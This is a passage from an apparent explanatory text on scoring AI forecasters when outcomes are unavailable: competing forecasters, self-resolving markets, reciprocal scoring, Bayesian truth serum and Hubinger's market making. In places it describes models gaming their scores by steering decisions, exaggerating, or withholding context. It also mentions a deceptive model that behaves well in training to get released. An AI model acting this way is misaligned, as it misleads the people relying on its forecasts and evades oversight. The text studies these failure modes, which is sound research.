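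Hiding the forecast, as with the counterfactual oracle, removes its influence but prevents anyone from using it. Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. For example, the model could give the chance that the bank fails if the government guarantees its deposits, and the chance if it doesn't. But if the government uses these forecasts to decide, the model again has an incentive to steer the government towards the more predictable option.

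Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero. For each option, the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast, then chooses the option that looks best.

In the hospital example, suppose both models have the correct probabilities. If both report them, each scores zero whatever the hospital does, because withholding care would make the outcome easier to forecast for both equally. If both report that 91% of patients die with extra care, either can do better by switching to the true figure of 20%. The hospital then gives the care, and the model that switched beats the other by 0.664 − 0.16 = 0.504.

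Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, without having to randomize. Hudson also shows that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee honesty whatever the decision-maker wants, so this incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. The reward for honesty about options she doesn't take is weak, but she can strengthen it by randomizing among the options she finds acceptable, so the hospital would never have to withhold care it knows a patient needs.

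The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, forecasters can again have an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose two forecasters agree that B has a 75% chance of finishing the project on time, but one thinks A's chance is 60% and the other knows it is 70%. If the better-informed one is honest, the manager hires B, and both score zero. If she reports 76% for A, the manager hires A. Measured against the true 70%, her squared error is 0.06² = 0.0036 and her rival's is 0.10² = 0.01, so she expects to outscore her rival, even though the manager has hired the person less likely to finish on time.

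Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes, and deliberately rewarded the model for influencing the decision. Without competition, the model's forecasts across all options improved at first and then became much worse, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. When the model competed against a copy of itself, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Competition also worked when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the two copies gave slightly different forecasts. In a second experiment, a model that had already learned to influence decisions stopped doing so when it competed against a differing copy, and it stopped sooner than when Hudson only removed the reward for influence. Hudson wants to see tests with real data and with forecasters who have different information.

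### A century of reflection

A forecaster might be asked whether people would agree, if they reflected for a century, that the welfare of people a thousand years from now matters as much as ours. Nobody is going to organize this reflection, so its probability c is zero and every answer has the same expected penalty. Weighting can't help when the condition has no chance of being met, and competing forecasters would have no outcome to be scored against. The developer can score only a smaller version of the question, such as how a panel would vote after a month of reflection, and can use a lottery to decide whether to convene that panel.

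If panels are convened mostly where the model is unsure, because those verdicts seem the most informative, the model can lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence. Suppose a panel meets with probability 0.95 if the forecast is between 30% and 70%, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. A model that thinks either verdict is equally likely has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24 if it forecasts 50%, but only 0.05 × 0.3125 = 0.016 if it forecasts 75%, because a panel will probably never meet. Weighting each penalty by the inverse of the probability that a panel meets (1.05 and 20) changes the expected penalties to 0.25 and 0.31, so the model does better by forecasting 50%.

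The lottery also makes the probability of an outcome given that a deliberation happens the same as its probability if we caused the deliberation. Without a lottery, people tend to organize long deliberations about questions on which opinion is already moving, so a model trained on those would predict too many changes of mind on other questions. A lottery can't solve this problem for a century-long deliberation. A society that spent a hundred years arguing about ethics would probably be unusually peaceful and patient, and its members might care more about the distant future to begin with. The question writer has to say whether she means such a society or people as they are now.

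To infer century-long verdicts from the month-long panel's, the developer has to assume something about how opinion changes in between. He can't simply correct for the panel's error rates, because he has no century-long verdicts to estimate those rates from.

The developer could look for a trend instead. Suppose panels endorse claims of a certain kind 40% of the time after two days, 50% after eight days and 55% after 32 days. Each period is four times as long as the one before, and a century is about five more such steps. If the increase keeps halving at each step, the share will level off near 60%. If it stays at five points a step, the share will reach 80% after a century. The three results fit both patterns. The developer could pay for a few 128-day panels, but they would test only the first of the five steps.

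He could also ask the panelists, at the end of the month, how likely people would be to agree on the claim after a century. This is better than a vote, because eleven people who each think the chance is 60% would all vote yes. If the panelists are rational, the martingale property implies that their probability already accounts for arguments they haven't heard. This version assumes that a month of discussion makes people good at predicting what others would think a century later, which can't be checked either.

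Both methods assume that the rest of the century would resemble the first month. A month is long enough to weigh the arguments that people already know, but a century would also produce new arguments and new people to judge them. For example, panels of fish-eaters might endorse the claim about fish farming 39% of the time after two days, after eight and after 32. The developer would conclude that opinion had settled, but it might change as soon as the panels included people who had grown up without eating fish.

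## Scoring forecasters against better-informed forecasters

If a question will never resolve, a developer can score one forecaster against another. Scoring a model against its own later forecasts is similar, but the series of forecasts has to end in a real outcome. Economists have designed schemes that need no outcome, mostly for people who answer questions that nobody can check. The simplest schemes fail, and the better ones depend on finding a forecaster who knows more.

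### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish that showed how to label large numbers of images cheaply for AI research. Two players saw the same picture and earned points when their labels matched. To prevent collusion, the game banned some words and paired players at random. But to earn points, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know which kind it is.

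The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose two models each give a claim a 50% chance of being true. Each then finds one piece of evidence that correctly indicates whether the claim is true 80% of the time, so it raises its probability to 80% if the evidence is favourable and lowers it to 20% if it isn't. The developer rewards each model for reporting a probability close to the other's.

A model with favourable evidence can work out that the other model's evidence is also favourable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the other model is honest, its average report will be

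0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.61,

so the first model should report 61% instead of 80%. But the other model can reason in the same way. If it reports 61% or 39% instead of 80% or 20%, the first model's best report falls to 54%. Each further round of this reasoning brings both reports closer to 50%, and the evidence drops out. A 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen shows that what everyone already knows in common is the most that such payments can elicit.

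Forecasters can also agree on a number that is unrelated to the question. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on one of these numbers, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, and zero takes the least effort.

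But suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number. Then 500 million is the only stable answer. So one forecaster who has her own reasons to be accurate can keep the others honest, provided they know she is there.

In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, participants received a simple signal and were paid according to how their reports compared with other people's. Over repeated rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Participants who received a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann warns that the experiment made cheating unusually easy because it displayed the possible earnings and let people practise over many rounds. A training run also gives a model thousands of rounds of practice and adjusts it towards whatever scores best.

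### A market that settles itself

A reference forecaster is one whose report the developer uses in place of the outcome when scoring other forecasters. In the example with the two models, the problem arose because the reference forecaster had only one piece of evidence. If it had three independent pieces, each 80% reliable, the first model's best report would be 70%. With nine pieces it would be 78%, close to its honest forecast of 80%. A reference forecaster with enough evidence is almost always close to the truth, so predicting its report is almost the same as predicting the truth.

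Srinivasan and colleagues build a market around this idea:

- Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability.
- After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
- When it stops, the last forecaster becomes the reference forecaster for everyone except the final k forecasters.
- Those final k, including the last one, receive a flat fee.

No forecaster knows when the market will stop, so the last one has the same reason to report accurately as everyone else.

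Let q be a forecaster's report, q₀ the report just before hers, and r the last report. Her score is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

A forecaster's score is based on cross-entropy. It is the log score her report would get on average if the answer were yes with probability r, the last forecaster's report, minus the log score the previous report would get on average. If the previous forecaster says 50%, she says 70% and the last one says 80%, she scores 0.17. If the last one says 40% instead, she scores -0.17. She does best by reporting the value she expects r to have.

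Rewarding forecasters for improvement makes it less attractive for everyone to repeat the opening number, because then nobody improves and all scores are zero. Honest forecasters with evidence score higher than that on average. An agreement to repeat the opening number is still stable, though, because a forecaster who departs from it alone loses points. An agreement to swap yes and no throughout is also stable.

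Using a single final report as the reference also matters. The developer could pay people sooner by scoring each report against the one made k places later, but if k is even, forecasters can earn infinite scores by alternating between 0% and 100%. Each report then contradicts the previous one as strongly as possible and agrees perfectly with its reference. With one final report as the reference, half of these forecasters would disagree with it. The intermediate reports also cancel out when the developer adds up the scores, so a market that opens at 50% never pays out more than 0.69 in total, apart from the flat fees.

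### Misleading the last forecaster

The last forecaster sees every earlier report and may believe a false one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market opens at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence moves her to 49% or, more rarely, to 99%. The second forecaster, who serves as the reference, has almost no evidence of her own.

Suppose the first forecaster's evidence moves her to 49%. If she reports this, the second forecaster will also say about 49%, and the first forecaster's log score will be −0.69. If she claims 99%, the second forecaster will believe her and say about 99%, and her score will be −0.06. She gains by exaggerating because the score is higher when both forecasters agree on a probability near 0% or 100% than when they agree on one near 50%.

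The remedy is to put many independently informed forecasters between her and the last one, so that their evidence drowns out her lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this works under several assumptions:

- All the forecasters start from the same beliefs about how evidence relates to the answer, and update rationally. They care only about their expected score, and all of them know this about each other.
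- Different pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, so that others can work out from a report what the forecaster saw.
- The forecasters' evidence is independent given the truth. Once somebody knows the right answer, one forecaster's evidence tells her nothing more about another's.
- Every forecaster's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and none of it is overwhelming.

Two numbers express the last assumption. The first, η, is a lower limit on how likely any piece of evidence is, whether the true answer is yes or no. If η is 0.2, every piece of evidence a forecaster might see has at least a 20% chance of turning up under both answers, so no single piece can be close to proof. The second, δ, sets a minimum for how much each forecaster's evidence depends on the truth. For each piece of evidence she might see, multiply its probability if the answer is yes by its probability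 if the answer is no, and take the square root. The sum of these square roots is 1 if her evidence is useless and 0 if it settles the question. This sum must be at most 1 − δ for every forecaster.

Now let Δ be the difference between her own probability and the report she expects from the last forecaster. If she is honest, and the last forecaster sees and believes her report, Δ is zero by the martingale property. If she lies, it is not, but the first theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues limits its size:

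|Δ| ≤ (1/4)((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η))(1 − δ)^k,

where k is the number of independent pieces of evidence that the last forecaster has and she doesn't.

Take η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, which would fit evidence that points the right way about 72% of the time. The first part of the formula is (1/4)(4 − 0.25) = 0.9375. To keep Δ within one percentage point, the developer needs

0.9375 × 0.9^k ≤ 0.01.

With k = 43 the left side is 0.0101, and with k = 44 it is 0.0091, so 44 further forecasters are enough.

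The theorem limits how far a lie can shift the last report, and a separate theorem limits how much the liar can gain from it. If the market stood at 50% before her report and Δ is 0.01, she gains at most about 0.015 points, compared with 0.17 in the earlier example. With enough further evidence, honest reporting becomes the strictly best strategy.

These limits are cautious. For the reference forecaster with nine pieces of evidence that each point the right way 80% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 13 points, but the actual gap was only two. Still, the number of pieces needed grows quickly as the evidence gets weaker. A one-point limit takes 21 pieces if each is right 80% of the time, 223 at 60%, and 904 at 55%. One more article about the ethics of fish farming may well provide evidence of the weaker kind.

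The waiting can also require many forecasters. With k = 44 and a stopping probability of 1/64, the market attracts 64 forecasters on average, and each has only an even chance of receiving a score instead of the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a developer with k trusted forecasters could put them at the end.

### Copies of one language model

A developer could cheaply fill such a market with copies of a language model, but the copies learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so their evidence is not independent given the truth.

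Suppose every copy has seen the same misleading argument and treats it as 80% reliable evidence against a claim. The first copy moves from 50% to 20%. If the second takes this report as independent evidence and adds its own, it moves to 6%. If each later copy does the same, the market is at 0.1% after five copies, though all of them have relied on a single argument. The first copy would have scored better by reporting 0.1%, so training would teach it to be overconfident from the start.

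If the copies recognize that they share the argument, they will all stay at 20%. The last copy then has no information that the first one lacked, so k is zero no matter how many copies take part. The formula allows a gap of 94 points in this case, so it gives no protection.

Copies of a language model give somewhat different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random, so the copies look more independent than they are. Suppose each copy's forecast has a random error of about 10 points, which differs from copy to copy, and an error of the same size that all the copies share. Averaging 44 copies reduces the random error to about 1.5 points but leaves the shared error at 10. The average is therefore a much better estimate of the model's usual forecast than of the answer to the question.

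A developer could give each copy different documents, or use models from several companies. Different documents help most when they contain the missing information. For a forecast of how common colds will be in 2040, one copy might read vaccine trials, another hospital records and a third the history of similar projects. The last forecaster would then know much more than any one copy. Copies that read different essays on fish farming would also learn different arguments, but they might all dismiss the same ones. Using models from several companies might not prevent this, because companies train their models on much of the same human writing. In the comparison of AI judges described earlier, when one judge was confidently wrong, three other judges usually made the same mistake.

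Karger and colleagues similarly rely on independence. In their example, a forecaster who has to predict other people's forecasts finds a useful article in an uncommon language. She wonders whether to use it, since the others may not have seen it. If the other team has 50 members and each has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But fifty copies of a model using the same search engine will probably either all find it or all miss it.

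### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose a method that is easier to explain than a self-resolving market. Organizers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases on 30 June. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions each. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, telling the first that the five forecasters closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100, the second that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide the winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for an accuracy prize.

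The table shows each group's typical error, where lower is better, and the time its members took. Error is the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the truth, rescaled so that the lottery group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

| Basis for the prize | People | Median error | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
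| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Actual outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Scoring people against superforecasters made them more accurate than not scoring them (p = 0.001). Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), but this doesn't show that the two methods work equally well. Measured by averages instead of medians, scoring against outcomes reduced the error by 0.18 and scoring against superforecasters reduced it by 0.12. The gap of 0.06 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.13, so using superforecasters instead of outcomes could lose none of the benefit or most of it.

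On a second measure, which used five estimates from each person, scoring against outcomes did better by a margin unlikely to be due to chance (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). This measure is hard to interpret, because Karger and colleagues measured the squared distance from each estimate to the truth, so a person does best by giving the same number five times. But participants had to give a range, from a number they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

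Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test the method in its original form, in which two similar groups predict each other. Participants had to predict people whom they probably believed to be much better forecasters, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful. The superforecasters, who played Anna's part, were also competing for accuracy on real outcomes, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when nobody plays that part.

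Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions with no answer to check. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, first without any new policy and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Nobody had to wait for a government to act, so the researchers could ask what would happen if one adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This avoids the confounding that arises because governments adopt mask mandates mainly when many people are dying.

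The teams gave fairly similar estimates, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they were competing to agree. They also saw large differences between policies. Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. Lehmann regards this second study as a demonstration of how to use the method.

Tetlock and his co-authors propose the same method for forecasts of human extinction in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Its clear advantage for such questions is that organizers can pay forecasters now, so a forecaster no longer has an incentive to report zero just because she could never collect her reward after a disaster. She still has an incentive to report zero if everyone expects the other group to do so for some other reason, such as not wanting to seem alarmist.

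### Other experiments with people

A large project called Many Labs 2 repeated well-known psychology experiments, and psychologists traded on which of them would replicate. The replications took much longer than expected, so the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. No trader objected, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. Lehmann explains that this is no evidence for markets designed to pay according to their own final prices, because the traders believed the replications would determine their payments and so had the usual reasons to predict the results.

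In 2020, Ahlstrom-Vij tested a self-settling market, which pays out its own closing price instead of the true answer. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn, after seeing balls drawn from it and watching the price. The self-settling market, which ended at a random moment, was as accurate as one that paid out the true share. But few participants passed a test of the rules, so many may have traded as if the true share would set their payout. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found that three kinds of self-settling market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and that none of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

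An experiment by Baillon and colleagues gives clearer evidence about effort because the researchers fully explained the payments to participants. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one. They could do extra work to draw a marble from that box, and more work led to better guesses. Participants betting on the right answer did the most extra work, those betting on what other participants would choose did less, and those on a fixed payment did the least.

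Agreement with other forecasters can also identify skill before outcomes arrive. Atanasov and colleagues added scores based on other people's forecasts to the usual scores on questions that had already resolved. In two past tournaments, the combination predicted who would finish with the best record more accurately than the usual scores alone, though the added scores were far more useful in one tournament than in the other. Because outcomes would decide the tournaments, those other forecasters had reasons to be accurate.

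### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed Bayesian truth serum, a different way to reward people for opinions that nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents accept a moral claim, but their average prediction was 25%. Accepting the claim then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and rejecting it scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Prelec uses a geometric average of the predictions. Respondents also earn points for predicting well. Honest answers have a higher expected score because someone who accepts the claim treats her own opinion as a sign that others accept it too, so she expects the average prediction to underestimate how many do.

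According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied the method to medical diagnoses, chess, judgments of art and political forecasts. It needs many respondents with the same starting beliefs, and it can give strange results when those beliefs differ. In one study of energy prices, experts earned high scores for predicting that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but negative scores for predicting anything in between.

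Most experiments have not tested the payments themselves, because the researchers only told people that honesty would earn them the most. Telling people this has a large effect by itself. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donations were real. When the question was hypothetical, people said they would give 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid said 47%. These findings are of limited use to a developer, because training changes a model according to the scores it gets, not what it has been told about them.

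The method also has a narrower aim than forecasting an ideal, since it only tries to elicit what people sincerely believe. If the fish-eating philosophers believe that fish farming is harmless, a perfect truth serum will get them to say so.

### Two questions with the same payments

The score in a self-resolving market contains three numbers, q, q₀ and r, all of which are reports. The true answer matters only because the forecasters have evidence about it and expect each other to use that evidence. The proof that honesty is stable would also hold if they were all answering a different question about which they had the same kind of evidence.

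Suppose a developer asks whether idealized agreement would condemn fish farming, and the market opens at 50%. Models that answer this question would settle at 90%. But the models were also trained on a lot of text about what educated people currently think, and they would settle at 39% if they forecast that instead. Both patterns are stable. For example, if the last forecaster will put the probability at 39%, a model that forecasts 90% loses 0.75 points, while one that forecasts 39% earns 0.02. The question's wording is some evidence that other models will follow the first pattern, but training rewards a model for following whichever pattern the others already follow, so the developer can see good scores in either case.

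The developer can influence the pattern by choosing the last forecaster. For questions about the world, they can pick one with a good record on outcomes and give it more time and more sources than the other forecasters. A model that learns to predict this forecaster's view of respiratory infections in 2040 will have to learn about vaccines and viruses, because that is what the forecaster's additional information is about.

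For the claim about fish, he could pick a model that has spent longer on the arguments. If the extra time helps it correct a prejudice that the other models share, scoring them against it will move them toward the right answer. But if it has only learned more about how philosophers tend to vote, the scores will train the other models to predict the vote.

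## Market making: predicting where a judge's opinion will settle

A developer could also score a model against a person's opinion. The person's first reaction to a moral claim may be worth little, so the developer would rather know the opinion that person would hold once no further argument could change it. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposes training one model to predict that opinion while another searches for arguments that would change the prediction.

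### One question from start to finish

Call the two models the predictor and the trader, and the person the judge. Each training question goes as follows:

- The predictor states the probability it expects the judge to give at the end.
- The trader, which can consult the predictor, writes the argument that will change this prediction the most.
- The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
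- The judge reads all the arguments and states her own probability.

Suppose the claim is that the welfare of people a thousand years from now matters as much as ours, and the predictor first predicts that the judge will settle at 70%. The trader argues that we owe more to people we have ties with, as parents do to their own children, and the prediction falls to 45%. The trader then points out that by this reasoning strangers alive today would matter less too, which the judge is unlikely to accept. The prediction rises to 80%. After a third argument it changes only to 78%, so the models stop. The judge reads the three arguments and says 80%.

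The trader earns the size of each change, in whichever direction, so it gets 0.25, 0.35 and 0.02. For each probability p that it stated, the predictor gets an average log score, as in the self-resolving market, but with the judge's final 80% in place of the last forecaster's report:

0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The predictor's four predictions score −0.53, −0.76, −0.50 and −0.50. It would have scored best by predicting 80% from the start, so training teaches it to anticipate both the argument about ties and the reply. Once it does, the argument about ties no longer changes its prediction, and the trader has to look for something else that will. After training, the developer discards the trader and puts his questions to the predictor alone.

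### Why wait for the prediction to settle?

A prediction is not yet stable if a further argument could overturn it, because the trader can earn a reward by making that argument. Hubinger explains this with a prediction market. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the judge ends up saying yes, and someone with $60 to bet also gets to choose what the judge hears. If he knows an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 90%, he can buy 100 shares, worth $90 on average. If he knows one that would lower it to 30%, he can buy 150 "no" shares at 40 cents each, worth $105 on average. A price that stays at 60 cents while such people are trading suggests that nobody knows an argument that would change it.

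The price can reflect an argument that nobody has made yet, because traders know that somebody could make it, so the predictor can be useful without the trader. For the same reason, an argument that persuades the judge only for a while shouldn't affect the prediction, provided that the trader could later supply the rebuttal and the judge would accept it.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong if a developer doesn't wait for the judge's opinion to settle. A judge gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim would raise this to 40%, and further context would bring it down to 20%. If the developer rewards information according to how much the judge thinks it has improved her expected log score, the claim alone earns 0.31, but the claim and the context together earn only 0.04. A model with access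 to both would therefore get a larger reward by leaving out the context.

To fix this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to advice about decisions and calculate the payments at the end, using everything the judge has heard. Measured against her final view of 20%, the move from 10% to 40% earns −0.05 and the move from 40% to 20% earns 0.09. This gives one model a reason to supply the context and another a reason not to make the claim without it. They show that when every model plays its best strategy, the first gives information that no later model can profitably add to, and the later models stay silent.

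This information need not be the best available. In another of their examples, a correct recommendation has a rebuttal that is easy to make but takes a great deal of work to answer, so the first model doesn't make the recommendation. Moral arguments can be like this, since answering a one-sentence objection may take a book. If the judge will read only ten pages, her opinion may settle on the side of the objection.

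### Models that look one step ahead

Hubinger wants the trader to optimize only for how far its next argument moves the prediction. His proposal resembles an older one by Katja Grace, who suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying him whenever he changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work because the liar could earn more by dividing his information into tiny pieces.

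Suppose, for example, that the question is how many of 100 coin tosses came up heads, and only the trader has seen them. If the trader reveals all the tosses at once, the prediction moves from 50 by about 4 on average. If it reveals them one at a time, the prediction moves by half a head each time, for a total of 50. A trader that maximizes its total future reward will reveal one toss per round, but one that maximizes only the next change will reveal everything immediately.

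Another reason is that a model that plans far enough ahead might deceive the developer by behaving well in training so that it is released, and then pursue some other aim. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. The debaters have to plan several moves ahead, so the developer must make sure that they don't plan past the end of the debate. Hubinger expects it to be easier to check that a model doesn't plan beyond its next step. He suggests that a person use the predictor to help estimate the probability that each model is planning further ahead, and that the developer add this probability to the model's penalty.

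### The comparison with debate

Hubinger argues that market making should come closer than debate to what a person would think after full reflection. On a question with many possible answers, two debaters present only the two most convincing positions, while a trader can bring up any argument that would change the prediction. On a yes-or-no question, he expects the two methods to reach similar conclusions. A disadvantage of market making is that the developer must train two different models safely instead of one.

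A commenter objects that market making is harder for the judge than debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion herself instead of only telling which of two arguments is better. Suppose she wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half. The other side picks the half it thinks is wrong, and they divide that half the same way. After ten rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can look up. With market making, she would need to see all 1,023 additions, since she has no reason to trust the trader's claim about half the list.

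Hubinger replies that the trader could quote the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list, and the judge would accept a total only if it equalled their sum. She can check lists of one number herself, so the predictor has to get those right, then lists of two, and so on up to the full list.

The commenter points out that early in training the judge would trust answers that are still wrong. The predictor might also defend one mistake with another. It could justify "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8", and then justify "2 + 5 = 8" with "8 − 5 = 2". This problem doesn't arise with a list of numbers, because each half is simpler than the whole, but the claim about people a thousand years from now has no obvious simpler cases. Hubinger agrees that experiments would help show how much this matters.

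He develops the reply into a mathematical result in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). The proofs treat the judge as a computer program that can solve only problems whose difficulty grows moderately with their size, and assume that training produces perfect models. He then works out which harder problems she could trust such a model to answer. With debate, she can trust it on any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Market making extends this to any problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. If the arguments may also refer to texts too long for her to read, market making covers every problem that a computer can solve at all. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, shows that a rival method called amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult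 the model, also covers the problems solvable in exponential time.

A reader objected that no physical machine could behave like these perfect models, so arguments about them may not apply to real ones. Hubinger accepted that they might not, and described the proofs as "something like analogies" for how powerful the methods are in theory. The proofs are even less informative about ethics. They require the judge to ignore every argument that doesn't have a prescribed form, such as one step of a calculation followed by the predictor's answer about what remains, but nobody knows of a form that only good moral arguments have.

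### Arguments that work because the judge is biased

The predictor's score depends on what persuades the judge, whether or not it should persuade her. Suppose she is one of the philosophers who grew up eating fish, and the claim is that the way we farm fish is a grave wrong. Whenever the trader argues for the claim, it can then add that fish are too unlike us to suffer in a way that matters, which she finds convincing because she would like it to be true. If she settles at 39%, training will push the predictor towards 39%, even if idealized agreement would support the claim.

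Hubinger acknowledges that a bad argument might convince people more than any good one, even after they have heard every possible reply. He thinks market making probably still reaches a better final result than debate, though he doesn't hold this view very strongly.

To make false arguments less effective, he suggests saving a copy of the trader each time it makes an argument. In the next round, the trader can question the copy or inspect its internal workings. If the copy knew it was lying, exposing the lie should move the prediction back, which earns the trader a large reward. The predictor would then learn to disregard such lies from the start. This could stop the trader from inventing a study about fish, but not from arguing that fish are too unlike us, because it can argue that without knowing or believing otherwise.

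### The order of the arguments

Another commenter imagines a first argument that makes the judge adopt an extreme opinion and stop reading. The judge won't see anything the trader writes afterwards, so the predictor keeps the same prediction, which looks settled. The commenter adds that debate seems to have the same problem. Saved copies of the trader can't help, since the judge would never read what they revealed.

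The order of the arguments can change the judge's final opinion even if she reads all of them. Suppose she would settle at 60% after reading about ties and then strangers, but at 75% after reading about them in the reverse order. The trader begins with whichever argument moves the prediction more, and the predictor learns to predict her opinion after that sequence. If the trader begins with ties, the predictor can be perfectly accurate at 60%, even though she would have settled at 75% if the trader had begun with strangers.

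A developer can at least measure this effect by giving two groups of judges the same arguments in different orders. Reordering is harder when one argument answers another, but the developer could still vary which side goes first. If one group settles at 60% and the other at 75%, the arguments weren't enough to bring people to a stable view. The comparison wouldn't reveal the prejudice about fish, because both groups would share it.

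### When the prediction never settles

The process may also never settle. Once the predictor gives the right answer from the start, the trader earns nothing, so the trader has an incentive to become unpredictable.

The commenter who raised the addition problem illustrates this with more coins. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 600 show heads, and both models have access to all of them. The judge will see only ten, and she assumes half of the rest show heads. If the trader reveals coins at random, the judge will see six heads on average and answer 6 + 990/2 = 501. The predictor's best prediction is therefore 501, even though the true number is 600. The trader keeps getting rewarded because the predictor can't predict whether the next coin revealed will show heads or tails.

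Hubinger replies that a trader that behaves this way accounts for how its habits affect the predictor, and he wants one that just chooses the best next argument given the predictor as it is. He says ordinary training wouldn't guarantee the trader he wants. He would add the checks for long-range planning, but notes that nobody knows whether they would work. The commenter doubts that the training would converge to the truth even with unlimited data.

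### Questions that take longer than the training

A further comment concerns questions that need much more argument than any in the training set. If someone had asked an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, three centuries of argument would not have settled the question. Suppose the judge's opinion settles within 20 rounds on every training question. A model that predicts where her opinion will settle then gets the same scores as one that predicts her opinion after 50 rounds. On a question that takes 500 rounds, the two models may give different answers, and the developer wants the first model's answer.

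Hubinger says he can't predict what a real model would do, since this depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows well. He guesses that simply scaling up the methods of 2020 would produce a deceptive model. If the model did honestly report the judge's opinion after some amount of argument, he would expect it to average over different stopping points, giving each later round less weight, instead of using a fixed round. If the average stopping point were round 50, the chance of reaching round 500 would be less than 1 in 20,000, so an argument that first appeared there would hardly affect the answer.

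Hubinger intends to wait until the judge's opinion converges. Stopping every training question after a fixed number of rounds would be worse, because the judge might still be far from a stable view and the predictor would learn opinions that depended mostly on her background and psychology. But the developer would then have to discard questions that took too long to converge, probably including many for which he wants idealized agreement.

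### Market making among language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a small working version built with freely available language models. The models could play both roles, but Holmes had not yet added the training step. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, also without training.

The same language model played both roles. As market maker, it stated a claim, its reasons and a probability. As trader, it was told to write one sentence that would raise or lower that probability as much as possible, without making up information. The market maker then judged the question again. The process ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 20 points of each other. This is a loose test of whether an opinion has settled, since a model that moved from 42% to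 51% to 60% would pass despite having changed its answer.

The questions came from five sets with known answers. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge. Scruples contains moral dilemmas that people posted online, and two parts of the ETHICS collection test moral common sense and judgments about justice. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of each model's first and last judgments. The table shows the average change from first to last, in percentage points, for each family of models.

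| Models | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Scruples | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7) | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4) | +5.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

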